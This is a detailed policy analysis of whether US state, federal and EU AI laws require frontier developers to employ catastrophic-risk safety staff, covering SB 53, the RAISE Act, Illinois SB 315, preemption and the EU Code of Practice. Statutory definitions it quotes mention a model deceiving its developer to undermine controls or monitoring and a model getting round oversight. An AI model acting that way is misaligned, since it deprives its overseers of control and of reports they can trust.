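Any of these bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 and 67 if everyone votes, so a staffing mandate that most Republicans opposed would need Trump's signature. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)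 identifies bipartisan openings but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government.

### What preemption would do to the state laws

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can also bar states from legislating on particular subjects, which invalidates state laws on those subjects even if a company could obey both the state and federal rules.

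Obernolte and Trahan first proposed this in June 2026, in a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would have restricted state laws on AI development for three years. DLA Piper thought the restriction could preempt the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not override existing state laws of this kind.

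The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. It covers a narrower subject but has no three-year limit. Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for third-party audits, incident reporting, and disclosure about catastrophic risk. Trahan's summary lists all three state laws as targets. A state could still argue that duties already on its books are not "new", but the section covers enforcing laws as well as adopting them, so the argument looks weak.

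The states would lose little on staffing. A similar federal requirement, with an annual audit, would replace their requirements that developers describe their internal governance. A future state law that required developers to employ catastrophic-risk staff might survive, because hiring is not disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting. A developer would probably argue that such a law obstructs the federal scheme, and courts sometimes strike down state laws on that ground.

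The timing is more worrying, because states might be unable to enforce their disclosure duties for several months before the federal replacements begin. Section 9 would apply as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks and hire auditors, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up its channel for incident reports.

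Trahan's revised version would reduce this problem by making the clause a floor, so that states could keep laws that protect people more than the federal one does and only weaker laws would be overridden. A state staffing mandate would then have a better chance of surviving, although somebody would have to decide what counts as more protective. Trahan published a summary of this version on 19 November 2026, but its full text had not appeared by the end of the month.

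### Should Congress set a single standard?

The tech industry's case for preemption is mostly about cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mainly because faster adoption of AI would raise tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The figure also covers state AI laws in general, so it is little help in estimating the value of displacing three laws that apply to a handful of very large companies.

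CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, makes a better argument about consistency. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his warning that states could define AI products differently and impose conflicting rules. He worries most about smaller businesses, which the frontier laws largely spare. But duplicated rules could also reduce safety. If four governments require slightly different reports on the same model, the specialists who should be testing it may spend their time on paperwork instead.

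Catastrophic risk also suits federal law because pathogens and cyberattacks can cross state borders, and the federal government has classified knowledge of weapons that state regulators lack. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote the bill that the White House opposed, accepts that catastrophic risks crossing state lines are a federal matter. But he objects to broad preemption and to freezing state laws for years while the technology changes.

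Many other state politicians agree with Butler. In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning that the industry would use it to get state measures struck down in court. The US Senate had already voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Butler instead wants Congress to match the strongest state protections nationally. Ordinary preemption would then resolve any direct conflicts between state and federal law.

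The case for a single federal standard on catastrophic risk is strong, but only once that standard is in force. Displacing the state laws before then would remove the only binding US rules written specifically for this risk, and Congress might never pass the replacement duties, or an agency might take years to write them.

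## Do the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require it?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law about catastrophic risk from frontier models, but none of the three requires a developer to employ anyone to work on that risk. All three require a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework that describes its internal governance, and to follow it. A developer therefore has to keep a safety team under these laws only if its framework promises one, and only for as long as that promise stands.

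As of December 2026, only California's law, SB 53, is in force. New York's and Illinois's both take effect on 1 January 2027, but Illinois's does not require developers to have a framework or an auditor until 2028.

### What goes into a California framework

The central duty of SB 53 is one long sentence in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A large frontier developer must write a framework, publish it on its website, implement it and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten things:

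1. building national and international standards and industry best practice into the framework
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing whether a model has reached them
3. applying safeguards in response to those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
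6. updating the framework
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering
8. spotting critical safety incidents and dealing with them
9. "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes"
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round oversight.

Item 9 is the part of SB 53 closest to a staffing requirement. Governance practices need people to carry them out, but the company decides which people and how many. A framework might say that a vice-president signs off every risk assessment and that a committee of executives meets each quarter to check that the tests were done. This would describe internal governance even though everyone involved could have a different main job. The section sets no conditions on qualifications, independence, money or time, so it belongs in grade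 4 of the five-grade scale.

Item 9 probably doesn't require a company to have enough staff to carry out its processes, because the company's duty is to describe its approach, and an accurate description of an understaffed arrangement would meet that duty. A lawyer could argue otherwise, since the practices have to *ensure* that the company carries out its processes, and they can't do that if nobody has time to operate them. The full text on AGORA also includes an instruction to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, which would support this argument.

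Thin staffing is more likely to put a company in breach of its duties to implement and comply with its framework. Suppose a company promises in its framework to run a full round of biological tests before each release, then loses the only two people who can run them. If it releases a model without the tests, it breaks its framework. But the violation is the failure to test, and the company could have avoided it by hiring a contractor.

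Item 1 could indirectly create a staffing duty. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI systems, calls for an organisation to assign responsibilities and provide the resources and competent people the work needs. A developer that commits to following the standard in its framework would take on the same duty. However, item 1 only requires the developer to describe how it approaches such standards, so the developer can adopt some parts and not others.

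SB 53 requires two other regular documents, and neither has to mention the company's own safety staff. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use of its models. An official who suspected from these summaries that the company had too few specialists could do little about it. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, notes that the office lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour.

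### How a company's own promise becomes binding

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* makes a large developer liable for a civil penalty if it fails to comply with its own framework, fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement or fails to report an incident. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue.

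Whether California law requires a developer to keep catastrophic-risk staff depends on the wording of the developer's own framework. If the framework says the company will keep at least forty full-time catastrophic-risk specialists who report to the board, the company breaks the law when it falls to thirty-five. A developer whose framework says instead that senior leaders assign responsibility for catastrophic risk as appropriate could have no specialists and still comply.

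SB 53 therefore gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep numbers out of the framework. The five leading developers had already left them out of the policies they published in 2024 and 2025, so the law may not have made anyone vaguer, but it gives developers no reason to be more specific.

A company can also withdraw a promise by changing its framework, which it must review at least once a year. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, so the public might not learn of the change for a month. SB 53 sets no standard for the justification and gives no official the power to reject it. "We no longer think a separate team is the best structure" would probably be enough, as long as it was true.

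The ban on false statements applies to every frontier developer, large or small. It covers materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from the developer's models and about how the developer manages that risk. For large developers, it also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Nothing limits the ban to formal documents, so it should cover interviews and blog posts too. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

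A chief executive who told reporters that fifty people worked full time on catastrophic risk, when only eight did, would probably violate the ban. Saying that the company planned to hire fifty probably would not violate it, even if the company later dropped the plan, as long as the plan was real when he described it. The ban also applies to smaller companies, but the penalty section does not, so a small developer could break the law by lying about its safety staff without facing this penalty.

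A year's pay for twenty specialists, at the salaries OpenAI advertises, would be several times the $1 million maximum penalty for one violation. The Attorney General might count several violations, perhaps one for each model that the company released without a promised review, but the section does not explain how to count them. For any company above the $500 million revenue line, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Its managers would probably worry more about being sued by the state than about the money.

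It is also hard to say how many companies these duties bind, because developers do not always publish how much computing power they used, and outsiders cannot easily tell which have passed 10^26 operations. In January 2026, LawAI counted OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer and xAI as the only other known frontier developer. The number has probably risen since.

### The senior-personnel rule that New York dropped

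In 2024, California's legislature had passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to designate senior personnel responsible for ensuring that employees and contractors followed the company's safety protocol. That is a grade 2 duty, though a loose one. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* lists other features of SB 1047 that SB 53 lacks, including limits on deployment, mandatory audits and a dedicated regulatory board.

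Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His main objection was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how people used them. The veto is therefore weak evidence about whether California would accept a rule on senior staff.

New York went further and enacted such a requirement in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original act required a "safety and security protocol" that had to describe cybersecurity and testing and designate senior compliance personnel. A general counsel with no background in AI safety might have met that last requirement, but investigators would still have known whom to ask if the company skipped a test.

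Governor Kathy Hochul wanted New York's RAISE Act to be closer to California's SB 53. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's. The bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, then negotiated a compromise in which Hochul would sign the original bill and the legislature would amend it.

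The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the earlier version and requires a framework on the same ten subjects as California's. It does not require anyone to designate senior personnel. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90 per cent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

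New York may have had a rule on senior personnel in force for about a week. Hochul signed the original law on 19 December 2025, and it was due to take effect 90 days later. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. Developers had little reason to act on the rule, because a replacement had already been agreed.

The amended New York act still goes further than California's SB 53 in places. It requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while SB 53 requires only a description. An official could use the "in detail" requirement to challenge a framework that covers governance in one vague sentence.

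New York also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state until it gives the regulator the names of three contacts. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. Naming contacts looks like a grade 2 duty, but a lawyer could serve as a contact, as under the federal FRONTIER Act.

The more useful difference is that New York's RAISE Act gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to make rules, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026) note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. It could probably make each large developer report how many employees work mainly on catastrophic risk and how much of the work goes to contractors.

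The office probably could not make a company hire anyone. Its express power to add requirements concerns information, and a developer could point out that the legislature enacted a rule about senior personnel and then removed it.

### What an Illinois auditor could say about thin staffing

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to National Law Review (2026). The law repeats California's ten framework items almost word for word and includes the same three-contact rule as New York's law. It also requires an annual independent audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as having "no analog in California or New York law".

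Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first counts as large if that is later. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency. If the company has materially departed from them, the report must explain how and why, with any recommendations for improvement. The report must also include a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel".

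A phrase in Illinois's audit requirement is the closest any of the three laws comes to examining staff. SB 1047 had an audit clause with very similar wording, but it also required the company to designate the people the auditor would ask about. Illinois's law does not require the company to appoint anyone.

Suppose a developer's framework puts a vice-president in charge of catastrophic risk and promises five kinds of test before each release. The auditor finds that the vice-president also runs two product lines, has two analysts and no budget of her own, and that the company released its last model before finishing two of the tests. The auditor would report the unfinished tests as a departure from the framework. The Attorney General could then seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, or up to $3 million for a later one.

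The law also plainly allows the auditor to write that the vice-president has too little time and too few people to do her job. But Illinois does not penalize a company for an unfavorable assessment of its internal controls, or require it to follow the auditor's recommendations.

Publicity might have more effect, because the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The company may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it might try to remove its staff numbers as a trade secret. It would then have to describe what kind of information it had removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow.

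Auditors will be able to see all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, although the developer may restrict copying and note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. However, the developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient.

The audit also tests compliance rather than adequacy. If a framework says only that senior leaders assign responsibility as appropriate, the auditor may have little to check beyond whether they did. A determined auditor could say more in the assessment of internal controls, but the law sets no standard for how much empowerment is enough.

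Like the federal FRONTIER Act, the Illinois law is stricter about the auditor's expertise than about the developer's. The audit firm must have experience working with frontier-safety specialists, and its report must list everyone involved in the audit. The law sets no equivalent requirements for the developer's own safety staff.

### Whistleblower rules without a duty to hire

SB 53 also protects some of the people who do safety work. Section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code, as FindLaw reproduces it, forbids a frontier developer from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company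 has violated SB 53.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. They must give the person who made the report monthly updates, and share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter, except any officer or director accused in the report.

If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. But LawAI points out that the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which would hardly deter a company with over $500 million in revenue.

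These rules make little sense for a developer that has no covered employees. For example, a developer must tell all its covered employees about their rights. But a developer does not violate the rules by having no such employees.

Who counts as covered is unclear, because the term depends on an employee's responsibility for the risk of critical safety incidents. The Labor Code's definition of those incidents, which Public.Law reproduces, includes four kinds:

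- someone gains access to, alters or steals model weights, and this causes death, injury or property loss
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model and someone dies or suffers injury
- a model deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

LawAI describes a broad and a narrow reading of "covered employees". The broad reading includes anyone with any responsibility for information security, because stolen model weights can mean lost property, and this could be a substantial share of a company's workforce. The narrow reading includes only the safety team, or only those members of it who deal with catastrophic risk. LawAI thinks the term probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way, but a court may have to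 decide.

Neither reading requires a developer to hire catastrophic-risk staff, but a developer without any would still have many covered employees on the broad reading and might have none on the narrow one. If it had none, nobody there would have SB 53's special protection for reporting a catastrophic danger when no law had been broken.

Neither reading covers contractors. LawAI notes that frontier companies often rely on them for red-teaming and safety evaluations, though some who work full time for one company on long contracts could argue in court that they are employees. A developer that replaced its own testers with contractors would therefore usually reduce the number of people the law protects.

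An employee who thinks the safety team is too small could have trouble using these rules, because a staff shortage is not in itself a specific and substantial danger to the public, though it may lead to one. The employee would have a stronger case if the company had promised a certain level of staffing in its framework, because breaking the framework violates SB 53. California's general whistleblower law also protects employees who are not "covered" when they report a violation, so any employee with reasonable cause to believe that a promised team did not exist could safely tell the Attorney General.

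Illinois's SB 315 copies most of the California rules but changes the details. Its definition of a critical safety incident leaves out property loss from stolen model weights, which weakens the argument that ordinary security staff are covered. It also omits California's special court procedures, creates no private right to sue, and does not list retaliation among the violations that carry its civil penalty. An employee who faced retaliation would probably have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act.

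New York's amended act has no whistleblower section, but the state's existing whistleblower law may partly make up for that. LawAI describes it as broader than California's general whistleblower law. It covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects people who report substantial dangers to the public even when the company has broken no law.

### The three laws side by side

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also compares the three statutes and describes them as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The table shows how close each comes to requiring catastrophic-risk staff, and includes the original RAISE Act for comparison.

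| Law | In force | Clause nearest to staffing | Grade | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Framework describes internal governance practices | 4 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, original | Replaced in March 2026 | Protocol designates senior compliance personnel | 2 | $10 million, then $30 million |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | 1 January 2027 | Framework describes internal governance "in detail" | 4 | $1 million, then $3 million |
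| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Framework describes internal governance; auditor assesses the designation and empowerment of senior personnel | 4, with an outside check | $1 million, then $3 million |

Cities are unlikely to require catastrophic-risk staff where the states do not. California's SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco could not impose a staffing rule. Chicago could not either, because Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. New York's act has no such clause.

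The Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026) groups Connecticut's new AI law with state laws that aim to curb biased AI, restrain "robo bosses" and protect children from manipulative chatbots. These problems differ from catastrophic risk, and a company could address them all without employing anyone to work on dangerous model capabilities.

Two California bills from 2025 concerned outside reviewers, and neither set a minimum for developers' own staff. SB 813, as first written, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state. Either bill might have created work for safety specialists, but mainly in certification and audit firms.

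### Is disclosure the right place to start?

Supporters of SB 53 defend its light requirements as a way to learn, since companies must disclose evidence that can inform later laws. In a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that legislators who act too early may lock in rules that do not work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious risks. The report calls SB 53 "a critical first step" and says that it should not be the last.

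This argument applies well to staffing. Nobody knows how many specialists a frontier developer needs, and the number depends on how capable its models are and how much of the testing it can automate. A minimum that seemed sensible when SB 53 passed in September 2025 could easily be wrong by now. Companies might also stop hiring once they reached the legal minimum.

The Carnegie report also treats the level of detail in frameworks as a choice California is still making. Its writers are well placed to know, though several people involved have since moved to organisations with a stake in the answer. One writer now works at Anthropic, another at the state office that receives the companies' reports, and one adviser at OpenAI. The report says they finished their work on it before moving.

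Stanford Law School's gap analysis disagrees, arguing that catastrophic risk calls for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance, while SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions". It scores the law against ten principles and finds three partly met, five vaguely met and two absent. Those scores need some care, because the two absent principles concern training data and explainability, which have little to do with whether a company can prevent a catastrophe. The low score for governance reflects the lack of a dedicated regulator, not a lack of safety staff. But the basic criticism is fair, because a company can comply with SB 53 by accurately describing a weak safety programme.

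*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that the federal government set binding standards of adequacy for developers' frameworks on a fixed cycle. Government examiners would do most of the checking, with help from accredited private verifiers. A framework could then fail for being weak, whereas in California a weak framework can fail only if it leaves out a required subject.

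Such standards could cover staffing, for example by requiring a risk team large enough to complete its tests before a release. But the government would need many specialists of its own to judge whether a team was large enough.

Starting with disclosure is reasonable if it gives legislators evidence they can use. SB 53 produces almost no evidence about staffing, because a company can complete every required document without revealing how many people do the safety work. California's Office of Emergency Services cannot easily change this, since SB 53 lets it make regulations only about which federal reporting rules can substitute for the state's. New York's new office could require staffing figures by rule once the state's law takes effect in January. Otherwise, the first evidence required by any of these laws on whether safety staff have real authority will come from Illinois's auditors, in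 2028 at the earliest.

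## Does EU law require it?

As of December 2026, no EU law requires a frontier developer to employ catastrophic-risk staff. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, but it does not specify who should do the work. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice also commit to assigning responsibility for these risks throughout the company, and to giving the people responsible appropriate staff, money and computing power. Signing is optional, and Meta has refused.

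### Which models the strictest rules cover

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to providers of models with systemic risk. A provider is roughly a company that develops a model and supplies it in the EU under its own name, wherever the company is based. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definition of systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and significantly affects the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because they could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition is much broader than California's definition of catastrophic risk because it sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

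According to the law firm Steptoe, a model can fall into this category in two ways. It can match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Or the European Commission can designate it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. A provider can contest the presumption, and the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter have asked the Commission for a faster way to do so.

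It is unclear how much of a developer's internal work the AI Act covers. The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, but Article 55, which contains the duties for systemic-risk models, covers risks that stem from a model's development. SB 53, by contrast, applies to a company as soon as it starts a large enough training run.

### What Article 55 requires

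A provider of a systemic-risk model has to notify the Commission that it has one. Article 55 then gives it four tasks, which appear in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* and Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024):

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming
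- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources
- monitor, report and address serious incidents
- provide an adequate level of cybersecurity.

This duty is grade 5 on the five-grade scale. Article 55 does not mention a team, an officer or a budget, so a provider could give all four tasks to contractors or to employees with other main jobs. As in California, having few staff would not in itself be a breach, though a poor assessment could be. Article 53 requires providers to document how they trained and tested a model and the results of its evaluations, but not who carried out those evaluations.

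The same Act does contain rules about staff for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Companies that use these systems will have to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and providers will have to set out the responsibilities of their managers and staff. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the high-risk rules will now start in December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. EU data protection law and the Digital Services Act also require certain companies to appoint compliance staff.

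This contrast may be only weak evidence that legislators decided against a staffing rule for frontier models, because they added the general-purpose chapter late in the negotiations and left much of the detail to a code of practice. A developer could still argue that they would have written such a rule if they had wanted one.

### Two duties that resemble staffing rules

Article 54 requires a provider established outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it. This resembles a grade 2 duty because the company has to appoint an identifiable person or firm. However, the representative can be a law firm or another outside company that has accepted a written mandate to carry out the provider's legal obligations. In practice, the representative keeps the technical documentation available and deals with regulators, which a law firm could do well without any expertise in AI safety.

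Article 4 concerns "AI literacy", the skills and knowledge people need to use AI systems in an informed way and to understand the harm these systems can cause. It applies to providers and users of AI systems, including developers that offer their own chatbots. The original version required companies to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had sufficient AI literacy.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, weakened this duty. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the package appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and would take effect three days later. Companies now only have to take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, and they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

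Neither version requires a company to hire anyone, so a company with no catastrophic-risk specialists could comply fully. The duty is to train people who already work for the company or operate its systems, and a short course on the limits of chatbots would probably meet it.

### What the Code says about responsibility

The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, has three chapters: Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security. The Safety and Security chapter is only for providers of systemic-risk models and contains ten commitments. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) is an unofficial copy of the text.

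Commitment 8 is the closest any EU document comes to requiring frontier developers to have safety staff. The first of its three measures, Measure 8.1, requires signatories to clearly define four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk and allocate them across the levels of the company, from the board and senior executives down to operational teams. The levels include internal and external auditors only "if available".

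A signatory can divide the responsibilities to suit its own structure. The Code also describes one arrangement in detail, and a signatory that adopts it, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have complied with Measure 8.1.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who has it in the Code's model arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
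| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and the managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with that work and checking it, including by conducting risk assessments | At least one senior executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the processes are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, supported by an internal audit function |

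The most important feature is the separation between the roles in the second and third rows. A head of research whose success depends on releasing a model still has to manage its risks, but a colleague without that incentive checks the work. The role in the fourth row is much like that of the internal audit team Schuett proposed.

Small and mid-sized companies can use a simpler version. One board member can oversee the risks, for example, and the board can provide assurance itself by periodically reviewing the company's processes. A well-funded start-up with a very capable model but few employees and little revenue might qualify.

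Measure 8.2 requires the company's management bodies to oversee the allocation of resources to the people who hold the four responsibilities. The resources must be "appropriate for the systemic risks" and include staff, money, access to information and computing power. The Code's glossary makes this list a minimum, so a signatory cannot provide computing power instead of staff.

The glossary also defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. That makes Measure 8.2 stricter than the Seoul commitment to "sufficient resources", which only have to cover the programme a company sets for itself. Under the Code, a company whose models become more dangerous has to provide more resources if the risk requires them. But the measure contains no figures, so a signatory and a regulator could disagree about whether a ten-person team is large enough.

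Including computing power also matters, given what happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team. A signatory could not justify giving its risk team plenty of researchers but too little computing power to run its tests.

Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture". The Code gives examples of what this might look like:

- leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff
- employees can challenge decisions about risk
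- people who assess risk have enough independence, and the right incentives, to give an unbiased view
- staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns
- employees use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports
- the company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year
- nobody suffers retaliation for giving the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe is true.

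These are only indicators, so a signatory that never ran a survey would not necessarily have broken the commitment.

### The rule on evaluation teams

Appendix 3.4 of the Code has a more specific rule about people than anything in Commitment 8. It requires signatories to ensure that model evaluation teams combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk. It suggests three kinds of qualification: a relevant PhD, peer-reviewed publications or equivalent experience; having designed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used; or three years' work in a directly relevant field.

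The teams must also have adequate time, staffing, computing budgets, engineering support and access to the model. Where appropriate, that access includes the version with the fewest safeguards, because heavy filtering may conceal what the model can do. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations.

Appendix 3.5 of the Code calls for independent outside evaluators "in addition to internal model evaluations". A signatory can go without them if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The wording suggests that outside experts should supplement rather than replace a company's own evaluators, though the Code does not expressly require the internal evaluators to be employees.

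### Could one person or a part-time group satisfy the Code?

A large developer could not satisfy Commitment 8 with one person, because it has to spread the four responsibilities over several levels. It probably could with a group of people who each do this work part-time, such as directors who sit on a committee a few times a year and a head of research who already has a full-time job. The chief risk officer in the model arrangement must not run research or products, but could also manage the company's financial, legal and privacy risks. None of these people has to be a catastrophic-risk specialist under the definition used here.

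The evaluation work is harder to do part-time. The Code requires every signatory to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. If one team spent 20 business days on each in turn, one model would take 80 days, and three models a year would take 240, about a full working year. Running the evaluations in parallel would be faster but would require more people. Signatories must also run lighter tests throughout a model's life and usually must update their report on their most capable model at least every six months.

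A frontier developer that followed the Code properly would therefore almost certainly need full-time specialists. A smaller provider with one model just above the 10^25 threshold might manage with a few part-time experts and an outside testing firm.

Commitment 8 is a grade 3 commitment for companies that adopt the model arrangement, because it combines independence from the product teams with appropriate resources. It also includes an executive who monitors risk, which is close to a grade 2 post. A company that designs its own arrangement falls to grade 4 on structure, because the Code does not require the same separation from the product teams, but it must still provide the resources.

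Signatories must also describe in their safety frameworks how they have allocated responsibility, but the Code does not require them to include staff numbers. They must send the full framework, with reasons for any changes, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, within five business days of approving it. The public may get only a summary.

### What signing the Code means in law

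Signatories can rely on the Code to show compliance only until a harmonised standard is published, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*, a copy of the Act's text as amended in July 2026. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers.

A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Article 53 applies this rule to the basic duties of all providers, and Article 55, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, applies it to systemic-risk models.

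The Code states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. But a signatory that departs from the Code has not automatically broken the law. To fine a signatory for understaffing its risk team, the Commission would have to show that the company had infringed the Act, for example because the team was too small to assess the model properly.

Article 56, the legal basis for codes of practice, requires the risk measures in those codes to be proportionate to the risks. A signatory could therefore reasonably argue against building a huge department for a model only slightly above the threshold, though this argument would be weak for a company with one of the most capable models in the world.

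### Who signed, and who refused

On 1 August 2025 the European Commission announced the first 26 or so signatories (Kroet, 2025). In April 2026 it listed 28 companies as signatories of the whole Code. By September its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, with eight names removed and one added. None of the eight was a leading developer, and the page does not explain their removal.

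| Chapters signed | Companies, as of September 2026 |
|---|---|
| All three | Leading developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google. Others: Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, ServiceNow, Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, WRITER, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Dweve, Domyn, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
| Safety and Security only | xAI |

Commitment 8 is in the safety chapter, which is relevant only to the signatories that have a systemic-risk model. But four of the five leading developers have signed that chapter.

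Meta is the exception. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code, according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. He argued that Europe was "heading down the wrong path" on AI, and that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Kaplan had a point about staffing, because the Code requires signatories to allocate responsibilities and resources, and Article 55 mentions neither. The drafters based Commitment 8 on the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk and on recital 114 in the Act's introductory text. That recital gives "accountability and governance processes" as an example of how to meet the duty. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but do not create duties. The commitment is therefore a plausible way to comply with Article 55, but not the only one.

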